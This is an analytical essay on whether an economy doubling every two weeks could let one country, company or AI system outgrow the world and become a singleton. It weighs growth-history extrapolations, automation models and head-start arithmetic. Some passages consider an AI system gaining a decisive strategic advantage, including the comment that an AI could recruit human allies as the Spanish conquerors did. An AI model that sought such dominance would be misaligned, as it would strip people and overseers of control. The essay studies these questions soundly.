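# Would a very fast growth transition let one actor take over the world economy without trading?

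## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

World output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and has come to double about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, according to the economist Robin Hanson's estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Some economists and AI researchers think growth could speed up again, so that the economy doubles in weeks, once machines can do nearly all the work that people now do. If one country, company or AI system began to grow at that speed while everyone else was still growing at the old one, it might "outgrow the world", meaning that it would come to produce nearly everything in the world within months, without conquering anybody.

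Spelled out, the argument has five premises. The last is really its conclusion, but it needs support of its own.

1. The economy may enter a regime in which output doubles about every two weeks.
2. One entity enters that regime before anyone else.
3. Within a year, that entity produces most of world output.
4. It needs no outside trade on the way, and it has no reason to share the growth.
5. It therefore becomes a singleton, roughly a single power at the top of the world that nobody can challenge.

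### Doubling times, shares and head starts

An economy's doubling time is how long it takes to double its output. If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential, and an economy with initial output $Y_0$ and doubling time $T$ reaches an output of $Y_0 \times 2^{t/T}$ after a time $t$. With a doubling time of 15 years, output grows by a little under 5 per cent a year. If output instead doubles every two weeks, it doubles 26 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 67 million.

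Premise 3 requires only a small part of that. Suppose a company's output share, meaning the fraction of world output it produces, is one ten-thousandth. If no one else grows, the company needs a little over 13 doublings, or about 27 weeks, to match the rest of the world combined. A country that starts with a quarter of world output needs just over three weeks.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that "everyone else stands still". Fast growth by itself doesn't change anyone's share of the world economy. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a United States economy eight times the size of Britain's. If both grow at the same exponential rate, however fast, the ratio stays at eight. A head start, the time between the leader's entry into fast growth and its rivals' entry, does change the ratio. Suppose two economies are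 the same size, and one starts doubling every two weeks, ten weeks before the other does. It doubles five times before the second starts, so it becomes 32 times as large, and the ratio stays at 32 once the second is doubling at the same rate. If the economies doubled every 15 years instead, a ten-week head start would put the leader less than 1 per cent ahead.

Somebody is nearly always first, so premise 2 has to mean that the head start lasts several doubling times, or a dozen or more for a small entity. The important exception is superexponential growth, where the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. A lead in size can then widen even if everyone starts at the same time. Davidson's own case for outgrowing relies on superexponential growth, which he expects might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

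### Autarky

Autarky means producing everything one needs without trade. A band of foragers that makes its own tools and finds its own food comes close to it, but no modern economy does. Chip-making, for example, is spread across many countries, and Davidson thinks no country could do every step alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. An economy's gains from trade are how much more it has by trading than it would have under autarky.

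Premise 4 claims both that the leader could keep doubling every two weeks with only the mines, factories, workers and chips it already controls, and that it would gain nothing by letting others in. One can be true without the other. For example, a company could sell ordinary AI services for cash, spend the cash on raw materials and labour, and use those to build robots and factories that can reproduce themselves. Once this robot economy was larger than everyone else's, the company would have little further use for the cash. It would have outgrown the world despite trading heavily, so premise 3 can be true even if part of premise 4 is false.

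Trade does change everyone else's position. People who sell to the leader get paid, so they share in the growth. Trade also contributes to technological diffusion, which is the spread of a technology from its developers to others by sale, copying, leaks or theft. For example, if the leader sells robots abroad, foreign engineers can take them apart to learn how they work.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantages

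The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its survival or supremacy. It would also firmly control the main affairs of the world it governs, such as taxes and who gets which territory.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one could threaten and that hardly anyone noticed in daily life. Bostrom also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all converged on the same values. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton may contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which no single agent controls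 the world, as in the present system of sovereign states.

The other term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has this advantage if its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious historical candidate is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. When Katja Grace's online reading group discussed the relevant chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), participants disagreed about whether the United States had such an advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had only just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe.

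Whichever of them was right, the United States did not try. A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and a singleton may result if the holder uses it. Premise 5 therefore combines two claims, that an actor with a large share of output would have this ability and that it would use it. Neither claim follows from the definitions.

### Who could the "one entity" be?

The United States produces about a quarter of world output by Davidson's figures, and the United States and its allies together produce more than half, so a bloc of them would need almost no head start. But countries and blocs do not act as single actors. American companies would compete to sell new technology abroad, and a government trying to outgrow the world would have to stop many of those sales, which would hurt its own economy. Members of a bloc can also see how it treats outsiders and wonder whether they will be next.

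A company, by contrast, makes decisions centrally, but it starts tiny and operates under a government that can tax it, regulate it or take it over.

An AI system is the hardest case to define, because it is not obvious when many running copies count as one actor. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI combined could be worth more than the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people control different copies. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes the conditions under which copies would act as a unit. It discusses brain emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do its work. Copies of one emulation start with the same loyalties. If they also accept deletion after a short time, before their values can drift apart, millions of them can pursue a common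 aim without any law to enforce cooperation.

The premise most likely to fail depends on the entity. A company needs a long head start, which makes premise 2 less likely to hold. A country or a bloc easily meets the numerical requirements but would have difficulty acting on a common plan.

### Where the argument comes from

The self-sufficiency premise appeared well before the current concern with AI. In 1996, Dan Clemmensen argued on an internet mailing list that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, would let a person make any item from a design, some matter and some energy, so anyone who wanted to could drop out of the global economy. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, replied that the cost of raw production does not drive the economy, and that somebody also has to invent new products, retool for them and market them. Hanson (1999),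 in *Dreams of Autarky*, grouped nanotechnology, space colonies and a "local singularity" as dreams of a future in which some parts of the world depend unusually little on the rest. Hanson wrote that the worldwide division of labour had made humans rich and that they were unlikely to give it up soon.

The list's members were already arguing about how large the entity would have to be. Hanson found it hard to take seriously the fear that a small lab might take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, put the minimum at a small country or a very large corporate lab and thought a large country more likely, unless AI could already do much of the design work when the breakthrough came. In *Total Nano Domination*, part of a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky worried more about nanotechnology than about car manufacturing because a factory able to build from atoms can find spare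 parts everywhere and, if it can build solar cells, can also supply its own energy.

In a 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that a singleton is a plausible outcome if one agency gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, because it could then use its superiority to keep others from catching up. His reasoning does not involve growth rates.

Shulman's paper comes closest to an early full statement of the argument. Shulman argued that, with doubling times of perhaps weeks, a productivity advantage from self-sacrificing emulations could quickly give one nation a preponderance of economic and military power, and that a large enough lead could let it disarm the others. This includes premises 1, 2 and 5, and something close to premise 3. But the advantage depends on other countries lacking or prohibiting the technology, and Shulman notes that they might drop their prohibitions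 to avoid being overtaken. The paper also describes a second way a singleton could form, in which several groups of emulations agree to police one another. Nothing in the paper requires the leading nation to do without trade.

*Superintelligence* presents the parts of the argument in separate chapters. In the first, according to Grace's (2014) summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Bostrom uses economic history to make another large change in growth rates plausible. The fifth chapter, on decisive strategic advantage, is about the gap in capability between the leading AI project and the next one, not anyone's share of world output. The two chapters are connected because the importance of a lead depends on the growth rate. Past technology projects typically led their followers by a few months to a few years, which is a small lead if the doubling time is 15 years but an enormous one if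 it is two weeks.

Davidson's 2025 essay is the first of these works to treat outgrowing as a route separate from military dominance and to address trade directly. But Davidson sets no one-year limit, and presents giving up trade as a temporary sacrifice that a leading country might choose to make. The argument is a composite, since none of these texts contains all five premises. One can accept some of its parts and reject others, as most of the people named here do.

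The argument also resembles a better-known one, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to automate AI research, pull further and further ahead, and develop weapons that could cheaply neutralise every rival's defences. The two arguments share premise 2 and something like premise 5, but the dominance doctrine's intermediate steps are military. Doubts that drone swarms could defeat a nuclear power therefore don't weaken the economic argument, and reasons to think chip supply chains are indispensable may do little to weaken the military one.

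### Who disputes what

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. Hanson accepts premise 1 and expects large inequalities between places after the transition. But in *Flexible Law Wins*, he thinks where the technology originates matters less than which places have the key inputs and a big demand for the outputs.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's reading group, starts from the observation that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical edge usually sells or leases its technology, and it still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its edge outweighs its small size. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and Christiano considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.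 At a two-week doubling time, though, steady growth would produce a 10,000-fold increase in about 27 weeks without any jump. The question is then whether the rest of the world would still be growing at its old rate half a year later. Christiano does agree that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post some years later, defended using the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as precedents for takeover by a tiny force. The Spaniards relied on local allies, but Kokotajlo argued that an AI could find human allies too. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to manage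 it, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

Premise 1 depends on where the two-week figure comes from and whether factories, mines and power plants could double at that pace. Assessing premises 2 and 3 requires calculating how long a head start must be, checking how far earlier leaders pulled ahead and for how long, and judging whether rivals would get the technology before the gap became permanent. Premise 4 depends on whether a fast-growing entity would need to trade, and whether outsiders could share in the growth or stop it. Premise 5 depends on whether an actor that produces most of the world's output can also prevent every threat to its supremacy.

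## Where does the two-week figure come from, and could an economy grow that fast?

The two-week figure is an extrapolation from economic history. Hanson fitted a curve to two million years of world output, found that growth had sped up more than a hundredfold at each great transition, and calculated how fast the economy would grow after one more speed-up of that size. Researchers who instead estimate how quickly factories and robots could build more of themselves tend to get a doubling time of about a year, at least just after machines replace human labour. Growth would have to be 26 times faster than that for the economy to double every two weeks.

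### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody measured world output until a century or two ago. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated early output from population using a simple relation between population growth rate and output per person. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones, which put about ten thousand protohumans on Earth two million years ago. The resulting series has 54 data points.

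Hanson then treated history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. The first attempt simply added four exponential curves together. It fitted well, but one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era and seemed to be there only to smooth the path from farming to industry. So Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that lets a transition be sudden or gradual:

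$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ the output of the new one. If $a$ is 1, the two add up. The larger $a$ is, the more abrupt the switch. The best fit had $a$ at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which makes the Industrial Revolution a very slow transition that is still going on.

This version needs only three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Hanson also included an earlier fourth mode, the growth of animal brains, but noted that brain size isn't obviously comparable with output. The table gives the fitted doubling times, how much faster each mode was than the one before, and what follows if the next speed-up is the same size.

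| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Next doubling time, starting from 6.3 years | Next doubling time, starting from 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years fitted, about 15 observed | 144 times, or 61 | 2.3 weeks | 12.9 weeks |

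Hanson's own results were 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". One of them differs slightly because of rounding.

### Six years or fifteen?

Starting from the observed doubling time of 15 years gives estimates ranging from three weeks to three months. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the pace the fitted curve approaches once the industrial mode has fully taken over. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was only partway there. The industrial row changes most because a slower industrial era also makes the jump from farming to industry smaller.

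Averaging the two human transitions shows which numbers matter. If $T_h$ is the doubling time for hunting and $T_i$ the one for industry, the geometric mean of the two speed-ups is $\sqrt{T_h/T_i}$, so the next doubling time is

$$T_{next} = \frac{T_i^{3/2}}{T_h^{1/2}}$$

The farming figure cancels out. With 6.3 years for industry the answer is 1.7 weeks, and with 15 years it is 6.4 weeks.

Some evidence now favours the 15-year column, in which every figure is longer than two weeks. In Hanson's fit, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020, when the growth rate is halfway between the two modes' rates and the doubling time is about 12.5 years. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Growth was not speeding up towards the 6.3-year limit, as the fit implies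 it should have been.

Hanson's later article in IEEE Spectrum has the same problem. He writes that an economy doubling about every 15 years would speed up between 60- and 250-fold and then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The published range is roughly correct only if the starting doubling time is six years.

The choice of formula makes an even bigger difference. With the plain sum of four exponentials, Hanson got possible next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. This model fits almost as well as the preferred one, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, and it did better when Hanson used only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. The true figure was 37-fold. The preferred model's estimate of the industrial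 doubling time, however, hardly changed when the later data were left out.

Hanson's published estimates also varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list announcement, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998), says that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, though people tend to drop the "weakly" when they repeat the number.

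### Is there a pattern to extrapolate?

Even the wider range assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones, and there have been only two unless you count the evolution of brains. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no very strong reason to expect the timing or speed of growth modes to follow any particular pattern. If they do follow one, he thinks Hanson's projection is a reasonable best guess.

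The ancient data are also bad. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel was criticizing a different theory of growth, but De Long's series draws on the same tradition of population estimates. Bad data affect Hanson's two-week figure less than one might expect. If the farming economy really doubled every 2,000 years, the jump from hunting to farming shrinks to 112-fold and the jump from farming to industry grows to 317-fold. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.9 weeks or 1.0 week. Bad data weaken the claim that there were steady growth modes much more. Garfinkel suspects that growth before agriculture was especially messy, because human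 evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the movement in population. If so, an average over that period would be of little use for predicting the next transition.

And a different kind of curve fits the same history. In Roodman's model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so there are no modes:

$$\frac{\dot{y}}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$, from data going back to 10,000 BC, is 0.55, which means every doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. At that value, output becomes infinite in finite time, and Roodman's median date for this is 2047. Nobody takes the infinity literally. In an earlier paper in this tradition, published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

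Two weeks has no special status on Roodman's curve. The economy reaches that doubling time about six weeks before the explosion date, and doubling times keep getting shorter after that. Hanson had tried a curve of this general type and found that it fitted much worse than his growth modes, with an average error of 10 per cent. But he gave the growth modes eight adjustable parameters and the rival curve only two or three. Roodman's curve also fits some of the data poorly. He writes in a post for Open Philanthropy that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicts from earlier data, and that growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts.

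Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, argued that steady acceleration deserves a higher prior probability than a model with three separate exponentials, which has more parameters and still fits the data after 1500 poorly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a clean sum of exponentials, and that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that it is easy to believe they had separate growth dynamics. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts interprets De Long's data, the same series Hanson used, as showing that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

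The data probably can't settle this. On either view, growth has sped up enormously before and may do so again. Christiano himself summarized the case for another acceleration, based on historical extrapolation, as "maybe, maybe not". Any particular doubling time needs other evidence to support it.

### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Hanson was originally sceptical that one invention could bring on very fast growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he pointed out that most production needs land, energy, specialised labour, machines, distribution and regulatory approval, so making one of these much cheaper gives only a small improvement overall. To bring on very fast growth, a technology would have to raise the productivity of almost every kind of capital. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, he proposed machines able to do most human work as a candidate. Wages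 make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect nearly everything at once. Making them would also take much less time than raising and educating a worker.

Growth theory gives this idea a precise form. In today's economy, people can reinvest output in more machines but cannot use it to make more workers, and extra machines are of little use without someone to run them. If AI and robots can do the work, that limit goes away. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where $A$ is technology and $K$ is capital, which now includes the artificial workers. Growth keeps accelerating if

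$$\beta + \frac{\lambda}{\phi} > 1$$

The second term measures how much research improves technology, allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The best estimate for the United States is about 0.32, so $\beta$ only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling the number of machines and robots could double output, $\beta$ would be 1.

Their simpler model has no technical progress, but growth still passes 30 per cent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000 and the economy saves around a fifth of its output. Economists who argue about "explosive growth" usually mean growth of about 30 per cent a year, which doubles the economy every 2.6 years. An economy could therefore grow explosively in this sense and still take far longer than two weeks to double.

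An economy's capital is everything it uses to produce things, including its buildings, power stations, chips and robots. If an economy reinvests all its output, it can double every year only if each dollar of capital produces about 69 cents' worth of new capital a year, after wear and tear. Doubling every two weeks would require each dollar to produce about $18 worth a year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast an economy could double. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and structures each industry holds. To these it applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can expand. The paper finds that physical output could double about once a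 year if robots and AI replaced all the workers but production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. With construction delays, output would still double in well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

These limits apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production after AGI to take several years, because there will be few autonomous robots at first and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world puts the doubling time just after AGI at about a year.

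Growth can look much faster if you consider only robots. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. But robots and chips are such a small part of what an automated economy has to build that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change Binder's result. Everything else the economy has to build slows its growth. Even if all capital earned the same return as that robot, output would still take about four weeks to double.

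Construction time is a harder obstacle than cost. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and getting new AI workers reduce growth only slightly, which is plausible at 30 per cent growth a year. The same delays would make a two-week doubling time impossible. If new capital took two weeks to come into use, each dollar of capital would have to produce $36 of new capital a year, instead of $18 with no delay. If it took a year, each dollar would have to produce over a billion dollars, because the economy would double 26 times during the wait. An economy doubling every two weeks would therefore have to build its power stations and chip factories in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision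 reducers, the gears that let a robot joint move accurately, would for now limit production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

None of this shows that two weeks is physically impossible. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double its mass in a couple of days using sunlight, water and dissolved minerals, and some bacteria double in 20 minutes. These organisms build complete copies of themselves from a few common elements, without a supply chain, but nobody knows how to build an industrial economy that way. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling times as part of an "industrial explosion" with three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. Present-day methods can't achieve weekly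 doublings, so anyone who expects them is relying on the technology of the later phases.

If growth sped up with size at the rate Roodman estimated from history, an economy that doubled yearly would need about nine doublings, over three years, to reach a two-week doubling time, and would end up almost 400 times as large. If each doubling sped growth up by only 20 per cent, it would need about 18 doublings, over six years, and would end up more than 200,000 times as large. There might not be enough energy for the second path. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly ten thousand times as much energy as people now use, enough for about 13 doublings from today's level if energy use rises in step with output. Better efficiency would allow more. But for an economy that starts at the present size of the world's, it seems a two-week doubling time on Earth could last for months rather than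 years.

### The bottleneck objection

Many economists think even yearly doublings are a long way off, mainly because production is like a chain whose weakest link limits the whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the US economy in a model where output requires many different tasks. They find that the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so a task's productivity grows faster once it is automated. About half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary of the same work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But the tasks that people still do limit how much automating the others can raise output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been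 automated.

The resulting forecasts, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary, are low. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that their paper forecasts output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, a doubling time of under six years, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) on the blog Bayesian Investor. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he expects automation sooner.

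In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy gives a simple version of the bottleneck argument. If machines take over half the tasks needed for technological progress, and the people who used to do them move to the other half, progress goes twice as fast and then stops accelerating. Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can take it on, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. Clancy and Binder disagree about how soon machines will do almost everything, and about whether someone will automate the last few tasks before they limit growth.

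The bottleneck objection is much stronger against the two-week claim than against the claims it was designed to answer, because faster doubling leaves less time to deal with the tasks people still do. If people do one task in 20, engineers and their AI systems have until the economy has grown 20-fold, which takes a little over four doublings. That is more than four years at Binder's pace, but nine weeks if the economy doubles every two weeks. If people do only one task in a hundred, the two-week pace leaves 13 weeks. For an economy to double every two weeks for a whole year without hiring anyone, people could be doing no more than about one 67-millionth of the work at the start, counting tasks such as signing off on a building site or settling a land dispute.

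Clancy also argues from history. Societies have long automated work through electricity, chemistry and computers, yet US growth per person stayed at about 2 per cent a year throughout. Besiroglu replies that those technologies each replaced small segments of production, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can do would replace large numbers of tasks together. His reply seems right for the kind of mechanisms Erdil and Besiroglu describe, but it assumes AI that can do nearly everything, including physical work.

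Recent theoretical papers mostly clarify this disagreement. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which using AI generates data, the data allow more automation, and investment supplies the robots and computers. Output there becomes infinite in finite time. The paper notes that Jones and Tonetti's framework can also produce a singularity if capital benefits enough from new ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats the warning that rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain growth while essential ones lag behind. So the sceptics' models also allow an explosion, and the disagreement is largely about when it would start.

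### Growth now, and what forecasters expect

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that rate the economy doubles in about 16 years. Doubling in two weeks would be more than 400 times as fast. Some of the growth came from investment in AI, so the figure reflects spending on data centres as well as anything the AI in them has produced.

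Few forecasters expect growth to rise sharply soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and the median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official and private baselines of 1.7 to 2.0 per cent. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so it missed most of this year's progress in AI. In August, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) still expected AI's effect on total growth to look modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades.

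Others expect much faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In the 2023 debate, which assumed AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 per cent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 per cent. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Even at three doublings a year, each doubling would take four months.

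Ordinary growth today is only weak evidence against a later explosion. If the change comes through factories building factories, as Binder describes, investment should boom and machinery prices should rise for several years before output doubles once. Hanson's curve gives less warning. In his example of a transition to a 2.3-week doubling time, the growth rate in the first noticeable year is just 6 per cent higher than before. That would take the United States from 4.3 per cent to about 4.6, a smaller change than often occurs from one quarter to the next.

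## When does fast growth make one entity dominant?

Suppose one small business is the first to double its output every two weeks. It starts at $1.5 million a year, roughly what eight American workers produce, while the world produces about $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year. After 52 weeks, the business would have doubled its output 26 times, multiplying it by about 67 million. If nobody else grew, it would then match the rest of the world combined. If everybody else also doubled every two weeks, the business would still reach $100 trillion a year, but its share of world output would be as small as when it started. Real cases would fall somewhere between these two, and we can calculate where with simple algebra.

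### How long a head start has to be

Let $s$ be the leader's starting share of world output and $D$ its doubling time, and count the world's initial output as 1. After a time $t$ the leader produces $s \times 2^{t/D}$. The rest of the world, if it stands still, goes on producing $1-s$. The leader has half of world output when these two amounts are equal, which takes a head start of

$$h = D \log_2\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)$$

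The last column of the table shows what happens if the rest of the world grows at half the leader's rate instead of not growing at all.

| Starting share | Doublings needed | Head start if output doubles every two weeks | Head start if output doubles every year | Time needed at two weeks if rivals grow half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the United States) | 1.6 | 3.2 weeks | 1.6 years | 6.3 weeks |
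| 1% | 6.6 | 13 weeks | 6.6 years | 27 weeks |
| 0.01% ($10 billion a year) | 13.3 | 27 weeks | 13.3 years | 53 weeks |
| 0.0000015% ($1.5 million a year) | 26 | 52 weeks | 26 years | 104 weeks |

The head start an actor needs grows only logarithmically as its initial share of world output shrinks. A company with 0.01 per cent of world output is 2,500 times smaller than the United States, but it needs a head start only about eight times as long.

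By the same formula, going from half of world output to 99 per cent takes as long as going from 1 per cent to half. A company that starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles every two weeks reaches 1 per cent after 13 weeks, half after 27 and 99 per cent after 40. After two months it would produce only about $160 billion a year, so outsiders could easily mistake it for an ordinary but very successful company.

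With a two-week doubling time, treating the rest of the world as static makes little difference, because an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by only 2.4 per cent in the 27 weeks the company needs to catch up. The approximation is worse with a one-year doubling time. The rest of the world would nearly double while the 0.01 per cent company was catching up, which would add about a year to the 13 years the company would otherwise need.

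If the estimates in the last section are right, a newly automated economy would double in about a year, so the yearly column matters more than the two-week one. At that rate, a country with a quarter of world output would need a head start of about 19 months, and a company would need more than a decade.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, assumes still slower growth, in the tens of per cent a year, and expects the leaders' output to far exceed everyone else's within at most a decade. This is about right for a country. If the United States grew at 30 per cent a year for ten years while everyone else grew at 3 per cent, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 77 per cent. An economy that started at 1 per cent would reach only 9 per cent. Both figures rest on the strong assumption that no one else adopts the technology for ten years. Aschenbrenner also writes that in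 a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but that claim concerns hacking and weapons. At 30 per cent a year, a six-month lead would raise the United States' share of world output from 25 to 27 per cent.

### When rivals start growing too

If the rivals enter the fast regime before the leader reaches half of world output, and then grow at the same rate as the leader, shares stay where they are. With a two-week doubling time, a ten-week head start takes a country from 25 per cent of world output to 91 per cent. It takes a 1 per cent economy to 24 per cent, and a 0.01 per cent company to 0.3 per cent. The company would still be far from dominant, despite having grown 32-fold. With a one-year doubling time, the same ten weeks would take the country from 25 per cent to just under 28.

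Because the rest of the world is made up of many economies, the leader's final share depends mostly on whoever comes second. Suppose the United States starts doubling every two weeks, China (about a fifth of world output) follows four weeks later, and nobody else ever does. Everyone else's share shrinks towards nothing, but the United States can't get past 83 per cent, because it started at 1.25 times China's size and the four-week lead only multiplied that ratio by four. To end up with 99 times China's output, it would need a lead of nearly 13 weeks over China, however far ahead it was of the average country.

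Rivals might also speed up without catching up, perhaps because they have older versions of the technology. If their doubling time is $D_r$, the time the leader needs to reach half of world output becomes

$$t = \frac{\log_2\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{D_r}}$$

If rivals grow half as fast as the leader, the leader needs twice as long to become dominant as it would if they did not grow at all. The 0.01 per cent company then misses the one-year deadline by about a week. By that time its rivals would have become 10,000 times richer, so they would be very rich by present standards even though the leader had outgrown them.

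Energy is also a limit in this case. When the company draws level, the world economy is about 20,000 times its present size, which is about twice what the sunlight reaching Earth could power at today's energy efficiency. Even a large country reaches this limit if its growth advantage is smaller. A country with a quarter of world output needs 32 weeks to reach half if everyone else grows at 90 per cent of its rate, and by then the world economy would be nearly 30,000 times its present size. In principle any lasting advantage in growth rate is enough to outgrow the world, but unless the economy becomes far more energy efficient, growth will stop before a small advantage can have that effect.

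Grace gives a reason to expect the rest of the world to grow at some fraction of the leader's rate rather than remain static. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which an AI system's improvement comes mainly from the system's own work. Before crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which Grace takes to suggest that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the system. A static world is therefore most plausible when the change comes suddenly, from something only the leader has.

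### When bigger economies grow faster

With superexponential growth, an actor needs only to be bigger than its rivals to become dominant, whereas leaders so far have needed an early start or better technology. Size is enough because higher output feeds back into faster growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that world growth sped up over the past 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. More output fed more people, who produced more and had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. AGI would restore it, with robots and chips in place of people.

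The simplest version makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. With $k$ as the constant of proportionality, Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world uses the solution of that equation:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

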